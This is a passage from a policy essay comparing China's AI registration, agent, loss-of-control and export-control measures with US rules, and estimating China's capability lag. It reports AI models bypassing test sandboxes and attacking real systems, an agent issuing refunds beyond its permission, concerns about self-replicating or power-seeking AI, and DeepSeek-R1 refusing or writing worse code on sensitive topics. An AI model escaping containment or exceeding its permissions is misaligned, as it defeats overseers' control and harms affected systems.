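Only one service changed its registered details in September and October. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently don't lead to a new entry in the public register. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which analyzed registration data up to April 2025, found only three entries each for DeepSeek and Moonshot, although DeepSeek had released more than three models by then. This suggests that developers go through the full procedure when they launch a service, not each time they improve the model behind it. If so, even a three-month wait delays a company once, while a 90-day approval for every model, as in the earlier American example, would delay every release.

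Small companies seem to find the process harder. They have fewer lawyers, and L-squared thought that most would have to pay a large company such as Baidu or Tencent for software that screens content. As evidence, L-squared reported that large companies made up 40% of those with synthetic-media algorithms registered by the CAC in June and August 2023. But Qi's *AI in Chains*, another ChinaTalk article, cites L-squared's estimate that smaller companies made up 44.2%. Large companies are also likely to have more products to register. Trivium China found 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliates, including a customer service chatbot and a tool for making dance videos. So the 40% may reflect how many products large companies make as much as any advantage in registering them.

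### Do content rules make models worse?

Qi expected censorship to weaken Chinese models because filtering would narrow the range of text they learned from, and because users afraid of generating something illegal would stay away, leaving developers with less feedback. L-squared expected the models to become less helpful and less honest. Both wrote in 2023, and neither measured these effects.

The security company CrowdStrike published one of the few measurements in November 2025. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding details irrelevant to the task. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request included no such details. The figure rose to about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.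 CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have had this unintended effect.

In the test, R1 wrote worse code in some politically sensitive contexts. This doesn't show that the content rules were the cause, because the researchers had no otherwise identical model without political training to compare it with. The test also covered only one model, from January 2025. The extra flaws appeared when the prompt mentioned a sensitive subject, and a programmer in Ohio or São Paulo will rarely mention one, so the result is weak evidence of how good the model is at ordinary work.

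Some evidence suggests that political training doesn't damage a model's reasoning. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided, and reported that the new version did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had suppressed those abilities, removing it should have improved the scores. But retraining can't replace whatever DeepSeek filtered out of the original data, so this result doesn't address Qi's worry about narrow training data. Perplexity was also promoting its own version when it reported the result.

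The clearer loss is foreign buyers' trust. A European newspaper can't rely on a chatbot that repeats Beijing's account of Tibet, and a bank may not want code from a model that writes worse programs for reasons nobody fully understands. Open weights reduce this problem, since customers can retrain a model to remove the censorship, as Perplexity did. Censorship may therefore reduce Chinese developers' share of the world market while hardly affecting their models' capability.

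### A heavy burden or a light touch?

L-squared and Qi describe a system that exhausts companies. L-squared wrote that "confused and overbearing regulatory action" was seriously compromising the spread of AI in China, because even low-risk products had to go through the procedure. Investors also punish companies for their models' politically sensitive output. iFlytek's share price fell by 10% after its study tablet described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" for starting the Cultural Revolution.

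Zhang, by contrast, argues that the same rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants AI to grow. The state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrain them. American chip controls and a weak economy have further reduced its incentive to do so. In her view, this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that better rules would have prevented.

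The history of the standard supports Zhang. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the 2025 version, and several strict rules disappeared between drafts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated *Cybersecurity Technology*, also finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly companies replace their models.

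L-squared's forecast about the spread of AI now looks too pessimistic. ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. Without the rules there might have been more users or better products, but that many people would not have been using AI if the rules had severely limited adoption. L-squared was more careful about capability, and wrote that it was unclear how much of the gap with GPT-4 came from compliance and how much from other causes, such as a shortage of talent.

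The two readings concern different duties, so they conflict less than they appear to. L-squared and Qi focus on political content and pre-launch paperwork, where the authorities enforce the rules. Zhang focuses on harms such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy, which she thinks don't yet threaten the government's hold on power. A regulator can be strict about criticism of the party and relaxed about copyright. Mondaq's finding that penalties concentrate on content and registration fits this explanation.

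Zhang's account also includes lost investment, which doesn't appear in any compliance budget. Between 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government suddenly punished its largest technology companies, and the unpredictability scared investors away from consumer technology. The government enforces its AI rules lightly today, but it could change its mind within weeks because fewer courts and legislators constrain it than in America or Europe. Investors may therefore prefer a stricter law if it is stable.

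The rules also benefit Chinese developers by helping to keep foreign rivals out. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. In early 2023, Zhang writes, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and later that year Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. In Trivium China's data, foreign companies account for only 0.5% of registered tools. Some rivals would have stayed away anyway, since OpenAI itself wants to keep its systems out of China. Still, a Chinese developer that registers gets a home market with little American competition, whereas SB 53 gives OpenAI no such protection in California.

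### How the Chinese duties differ from Western ones

Chinese registration and Western safety mandates mostly deal with different dangers. SB 53 is about catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an AI that escapes its developer's control. The Chinese standard's list of 31 risks includes neither by name, though a recipe for a weapon would presumably count as endangering national security. The 2024 document told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these abilities, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. China took up loss of control separately in 2026, in its work on AI agents. The closest overlap is with the EU, since both systems include duties on copyright and model security.

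The duties also begin at different points. The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a Chinese company uses only internally, so the company can train and use it for as long as it likes without registering it. If the company wants to offer the model to the public, the required assessment covers the training data. California's quarterly risk summaries cover a large developer's internal models too. That difference could matter if AI starts to improve itself, because the decisive work would then happen inside the laboratories, where the Chinese registration rules place no burden on developers.

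China's system is stricter at the public launch because the developer has to satisfy an official first. If the 2023 estimate of two to three months still holds, a new Chinese chatbot waits about as long for its first launch as an American model would under a law requiring 60 to 90 days of federal testing. Opponents of such a law therefore couldn't fairly claim that Chinese companies launch products freely. But the Chinese wait seems to apply once per service rather than once per model.

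Registration probably reduces a Chinese developer's capability by much less than the 6 units assumed in the three-firm example. Its main effects are delayed launches, lost consumer products and extra staff, which hurt a company's sales in China more than the quality of its models. These effects offset some of the commercial disadvantage that a disclosure law like SB 53 creates for American companies, and may well exceed it. They would do almost nothing to offset an American limit on training.

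## China's 2026 rules on AI agents, loss of control and exports

China's registration requirement does little to address the dangers that laws like SB 53 are meant to reduce, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. But Chinese officials have written about that danger since 2024, and in 2026 they began making policy on it. In October they also proposed export controls on the country's most capable models. Both steps are evidence against the premise that China will not slow its own developers, although most of the new measures are not yet binding.

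### How loss of control entered Chinese policy

China published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. According to Outlook India, drawing on Reuters reporting, the framework could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with people for control. The CAC's September 2025 revision added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could precede this. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

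Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The framework is official guidance, so a developer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. Chinese officials tend to treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern with standards, security assessments and outside testing. They have not proposed anything like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

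Chinese officials have also raised concerns about American models. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Later that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen's concern gives Beijing little reason to slow down Chinese developers, and could even be a reason to speed them up if officials think China needs equally capable models for defense.

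### The May policy on agents

On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists four areas of measures, but only one is safety; the others are technical foundations, practical applications and cooperation within the industry. The agencies identified 19 uses for agents and want adoption of agents and other new smart products to exceed 70% by 2027, according to cnyes' *中國三部門聯合發表新規* (2026).

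The safety measures list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under these measures, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behavior, and at recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own, and should keep the final say.

The term seems to fit everyday failures better than the power-seeking AI described in the framework. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* gives the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but has permission to issue refunds, and does so. Still, a company that can stop an agent from issuing refunds has some of the controls it needs to stop one from breaking into another company's servers.

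Outlook India describes these measures as requirements, but Mondaq calls the document a policy. It has applied since May, but the penalties would have to come from other laws. According to Mondaq, a company whose agent deleted a customer's data or leaked personal information could already face fines and lawsuits under the rules on cybersecurity, privacy, contracts and liability for harm. The policy therefore probably adds little to a developer's costs, especially since a bank would be unlikely to buy an agent it couldn't stop, even without the policy.

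### A standard, a benchmark and a law still to come

The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. It could matter more than the policy because companies would have to follow it, whereas the current standard for chatbots is only a recommendation. The agent safety standard has no public date. The separate national standards on agents that China published in June cover how agents identify themselves and work together, as Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026) explains.

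In July, a research center under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not among them, though a test of value alignment might include it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard for registering chatbots, so it may mostly be a better test for the risks already in that standard. The center's notice does not require developers to take the test.

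China has no general AI law, and its plans for one have advanced slowly. In March 2026 the national legislature promised only "further research" (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). In May the central government said it would accelerate comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 bills it planned to submit that year was an AI law (National Law Review, *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no date for a draft.

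Three days later the legislature adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. On AI, it only ratified the agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The closest equivalent to an AI statute is the revised Cybersecurity Law, which has included some AI provisions since January 1, 2026.

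| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom does it affect? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No, it is guidance | AI developers and users | First version September 2024, third September 2026 |
| Policy on agents | Not by itself | Agencies, and developers of agents | May 8, 2026 |
| Agent safety standard | It would | Probably developers of agents | No date |
| Safety benchmark | No sign that it will | Companies that choose to take part | Under construction since July 2026 |
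| Comprehensive AI law | It would | Unknown | No date |
| Registration of AI technology exports | Yes | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | October 16, 2026 |
| Export bans and licenses for those technologies | They would | The same exporters | No date |

### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

Developers can take precautions without a law. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. In November 2026, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a pact on trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, according to People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Both are voluntary, like the White House accord that American companies signed in September.

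Chinese developers differ most clearly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in what they disclose. Those three companies published safety frameworks before California required them. In China, some of the closest equivalents come from research institutes. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including loss of control, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have no duty to follow it. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported in October that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing.

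In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, DeepSeek and Z.ai both got an F, while Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got a C or C+, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got around a D. Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies, so nationality explains only part of the gap.

The index rewards published policies and self-governance, and the institute acknowledged in July 2025 that Chinese companies rely less on these because they already have to follow state rules. A low grade shows that a company discloses little, but the company may test more than it discloses. The grades are also a year old and predate the policy on agents.

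In August 2026, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. The risk of a model escaping its test environment is therefore no longer limited to American models. American companies disclose more, but that did not prevent their accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which analyzed the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

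### The draft export controls

On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) gave the public until November 15 to comment.

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licenses for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the banned technologies, which include models trained on China's most sensitive data, powerful agents for defense or core government systems, and AI that generates malicious code above certain thresholds. Colville adds that the relevant abilities include escaping from sandboxes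 and self-replicating.

These abilities are close to those covered by Western safety laws, but the draft controls only exports. A Chinese company could still build a model that writes malicious code and copies itself, as long as it kept the model in China.

The draft would require a license to export the core technology of frontier models, such as weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training. A model is covered if it meets any one of three criteria.

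| Test | Which Chinese models pass it? |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations in training | None by October 20, 2026. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| In the global top ten for performance, special skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

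The model counts come from ChinaTalk (2026), which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The computing threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. A Chinese model would reach it in a year if the computing used in the largest Chinese training run grew fivefold a year, or in about a year and a half if it grew threefold.

The second test covers more models now because many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion for each token. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, to reach 10^26 calculations it would need about 175 trillion training tokens, about 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the second test by building a model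 with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a cheap model, but Colville found that it ranked first on OpenRouter's list of most-used models, so its popularity alone might bring it under the controls. A model could also need a license because it ranked tenth in the world for safety.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology to a foreign user or let a foreigner become its owner or controller, and the ministry can add other cases. They must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement also covers exports already under way. For now the ministry is mainly collecting information, since registration is not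 a license.

The ministries don't seem to have adopted the rest of the proposed changes by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported on November 17 that the consultation had ended but still called the changes proposals, as did the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on December 3.

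### What the controls would cost Chinese developers

A Chinese company could still serve foreign customers through apps, websites or an API, which lets a customer's software use a model running on the developer's computers. The ministry says these services don't count as exports of a model, because the model stays with the developer. An export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country.

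Putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. If the developer owns the foreign cloud, it could get an "automatic" license, which the ministry promises to issue almost immediately after the company applies. A developer that wanted Amazon to host an unpublished model would apparently need an ordinary license. That requirement could drive away customers who want a model to run close to their own data, but most buyers could still use the API.

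The draft is less clear about training abroad. Chinese developers rent foreign data centers partly because American export controls keep many of the best chips out of China. To train a model in a rented data center in Malaysia, a company has to send code there, and perhaps an earlier version of the model. That seems to count as an export under the ministry's test. The automatic licenses would cover data centers that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and joint research that uses foreign resources, but ordinary rentals aren't on the ministry's list. If rentals need full licenses, the controls could leave developers with less computing power, which would hurt capability more than any other part of the draft.

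Developers that publish weights should also be eligible for automatic licenses, and technology that is already public is exempt. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption rewards companies for publishing large models before the rules become final. Colville found no existing procedure for automatic technology licenses, but automatic licenses for imported goods usually take ten working days. If technology licenses took as long, a developer would publish each new model about two weeks late, with little effect on its research.

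The greater risk is that the ministry could later slow the process down. In 2025 it took so long over ordinary licenses for rare earths that it crippled supplies in other countries, Colville writes. Four days after the October announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks similar software could need a license under the draft, because the controls cover technology that speeds up a restricted model. A company that doesn't know whether its next release needs permission may delay it or ask the ministry first.

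The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls are likely to hamper development, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. This seems overstated, because the controls would only affect where Alibaba could send the weights. It could still train and use models of that size in China without an export license, and sell access to them abroad.

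Startups that want foreign investors may have the most to lose. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and ordered the parties to undo it about two weeks before the policy on agents appeared. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export license even if the company had moved to Singapore first. A founder who can't sell to Meta or Google has fewer buyers, so investors may offer less from the start. It is still unclear how the rules would treat a foreign investor who buys a small stake without gaining control, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

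This could weaken Chinese developers over several years, though American rules on investment in Chinese AI already keep some of that money away. It could also help them, because a founder who can't take the company's technology abroad may stay in China, and the engineers may stay too.

### Safety, industry and leverage

The commerce ministry presents the AI controls mainly as safety measures. Its spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defense companies or core government systems, and that the controls should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua also reports a second aim, to encourage open-source development and international cooperation, which is why there are automatic licenses.

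The safety reason fits the ban on exporting tools for malicious code better than it fits much of the list. A license requirement for memory chip designs doesn't keep AI under human control, and a model can meet the top-ten test because it is popular or was cheap to train, whether or not it is dangerous. These parts make more sense as protection for valuable technology. ChinaTalk classifies the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data, cyberattacks and minority languages as mainly about state security.

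There is a safety argument for treating API access differently from the export of weights, because a developer can't recall weights that it has sent abroad. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through the API, but the developer can watch for misuse and close the criminal's account.

State media are more open about industrial motives. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, in Global Times, says that managing the list safeguards China's "economic and technological rights and interests". It complains that American investment rules have led some funds to make Chinese startups leave the country, including a leading AI video company that moved its whole team from Shenzhen to the United States. ChinaTalk adds a strategic motive, which is that including AI in the list gives Beijing another possible source of leverage. In recent years, the list has mostly covered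 technologies that the rest of the world depends on China for, such as rare earth processing.

The controls could still make the world safer, whatever Beijing's motives. The automatic licenses would apply only to restricted technologies, not banned ones, so a Chinese developer apparently couldn't get one to publish a model that met the thresholds for malicious code. If Beijing enforced that ban, a Western testing rule for cyberattacks would protect people for longer, because an equally dangerous Chinese open-weight model would not be available so soon. The ban would do less against biological weapons, because none of the 23 AI entries covers a model's ability to help make them.

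### How much of the premise survives?

China is regulating AI, despite the claim that it won't. In September, Wang Changqing, a division head at the China Internet Network Information Center, said that Chinese authorities had drawn up about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). An employee of the developer MiniMax praised the policy environment in the same article, but a Chinese company is unlikely to criticize the government in a state newspaper.

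But opponents of Western mandates can claim, more narrowly, that China won't slow down its frontier developers for the sake of safety, and the evidence so far supports that claim. None of the 2026 measures in force limits how large a model a company may train, requires it to test for loss of control before release, or makes it wait before using a new model for research. The policy on agents comes closest to a Western safety mandate, but it is mostly a plan to spread agents through the economy.

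This matters little in a debate about California's SB 53, which doesn't slow American developers much either. With registration at home and new paperwork for exports, a Chinese developer may already deal with officials more than an American one does under SB 53. It matters much more in a debate about a pause or a limit on training, because China has neither and has announced no plans for either.

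Beijing could change this faster than Congress. The mandatory standard for agents will be the best early evidence of whether it intends to. If the final text requires developers to test for escape and self-replication, and regulators keep products that fail off the market, Chinese companies will face a stricter safety requirement than any in California. If the text mainly repeats the May policy, American legislators will have little reason to expect China to match a costly mandate without an agreement.

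## How far Chinese developers trail and what their progress depends on

If China won't match a burdensome American mandate, how much delay the United States can tolerate depends on how far ahead its developers are. Estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, partly because researchers test different models on different tasks. Some widely quoted figures for the lead don't measure time.

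### Months and percentages

Researchers usually measure the lag in months by finding the first leading American model that scored at least as well as a given Chinese model, then counting the time between the two releases. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best American model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60 by then, and Z.ai might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

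Stanford's AI Index reported that the American margin on Chatbot Arena fell from about 9% to about 2%, but these percentages don't measure how many months Chinese developers trail. Arena ratings come from people's votes, and the scale has no natural zero. If an American model is rated 1,400 and a Chinese model 1,377, the American model's rating is 1.7% higher, and by the usual formula people should prefer its answers about 53% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave those preferences unchanged but cut the gap to 1%. Converting the 23 points into months also requires knowing how fast American ratings were rising. The Chinese model would be a little over two months behind if they were rising by 10 points a month, and almost eight months behind if they were rising by 3.

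Gaps in test scores can understate how far ahead the leading models are. In 2023 the best Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind the best American one on a multiple-choice test, and an earlier edition of the AI Index said the American lead in quality had since disappeared, according to Scientific American. But once the leading models answer most questions correctly, they can't pull much further ahead on the same test, however much they improve.

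The percentages for 2026 also disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index was 28% below the best American one. The American lead may have grown in the autumn, but comparing percentages from different scales can't show that.

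### What the tests found in 2026

The most useful estimates of Chinese developers' lag come from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI. The two government bodies run their own tests, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates appear in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and related pages.

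| Who measured it | Which models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including some unpublished tests | About 8 months |
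| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields, including an unpublished test | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure covers only models that anyone can download, over a period of five months, while its seven-month figure covers all Chinese models over several years. Estimates of a single model's lag are less reliable than averages over several models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so K2.6 was between five and eight and a half months behind. The margin of error on its score ran from 148 to 159, a range that includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

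CAISI uses a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. By this method, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

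In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 got 97% on a public mathematics test, against 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 got 44% and Opus 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them for their results.

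Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided that problem by running the Chinese models on servers it rented.

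UK AISI measured two kinds of cyber ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers had narrowed the gap. But the estimate covers only cyber ability, and it isn't a forecast of when Chinese developers will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen.

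Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, produced the most conflicting results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up".

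A week after the release, the two government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave K3 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write attacks that exploited them. K3 never gained full control, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. In the network simulation, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The assessment was preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Still, K3 could be close to the frontier in web design but far behind it in writing exploits.

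By late November, Tom's Hardware was warning that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Artificial Analysis changed its index between June and November, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 47 in November doesn't mean it was worse than GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June. All these measurements also compare released models and exclude any that developers use only internally.

Chinese developers now probably trail by six or seven months in general capability. The lag is probably shorter for the kinds of coding they concentrate on, and longer for tasks unlike any in the public benchmarks.

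### What more chips would be worth

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projected how much each country would add in 2026, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports IFP's results for three situations. The essay's rule is that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, so a compute ratio of r would support a lead of 12 to 24 months times log₁₀(r).

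| Situation in 2026 | Compute the United States adds for each unit China adds | Lead this ratio would support |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling and no sales of advanced chips | 31 | 18 to 36 months |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 | 12 to 24 months |
| The United States also sells advanced chips | About 2 | 4 to 7 months |

These ratios compare the chips each country adds in a year, so the totals would change more slowly. IFP also described a case in which very large sales would let China add more compute than the United States. The essay's figure for safety laws, a fall from 10 to about 9.8, is tiny by comparison.

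By the same rule, the present 16-fold advantage should give American developers a lead of 14 to 29 months, at least twice the measured lead. One explanation is that Chinese developers save effort by following American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. That estimate is near the bottom of the range, but the rule is too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

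Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of GPT-5's compute, and the model scored almost as well (148 against 150) less than six months after GPT-5's release. But Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative, and a later model can use better methods whichever country it comes from. The essay's author thinks Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once the chips are properly counted.

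Chinese developers often say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He thought a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Developers who want more chips have a reason to complain, but these statements are fairly credible because admitting weakness could put off customers and investors.

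### Chip sales, rented chips and Beijing's preferences

The Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales could have brought the third situation in IFP's projection much closer. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 calculations in 90 days, over ten times as many as the largest known Chinese training run used. But Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

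Chinese developers can also rent American chips in other countries. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule, effective November 19, that requires licenses for large amounts of such computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot trains mainly on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. A person who knows its operations said that losing this access completely could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, because China doesn't have enough spare capacity to replace it. In that case, Kimi K4 might appear around mid-2027.

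The extra six months would roughly equal the entire American lead, whereas a law like SB 53 sets a developer of OpenAI's size back a few days at most. But the six-month estimate comes from one anonymous person and assumes a complete cutoff. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about their computing power.

Congress may make the restrictions permanent. Lau and colleagues list four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers want to add to the annual defense bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act, is meant to help detect smuggling by verifying where exported chips are. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. Fear of China has persuaded politicians to regulate chips, the opposite of its effect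 on safety laws.

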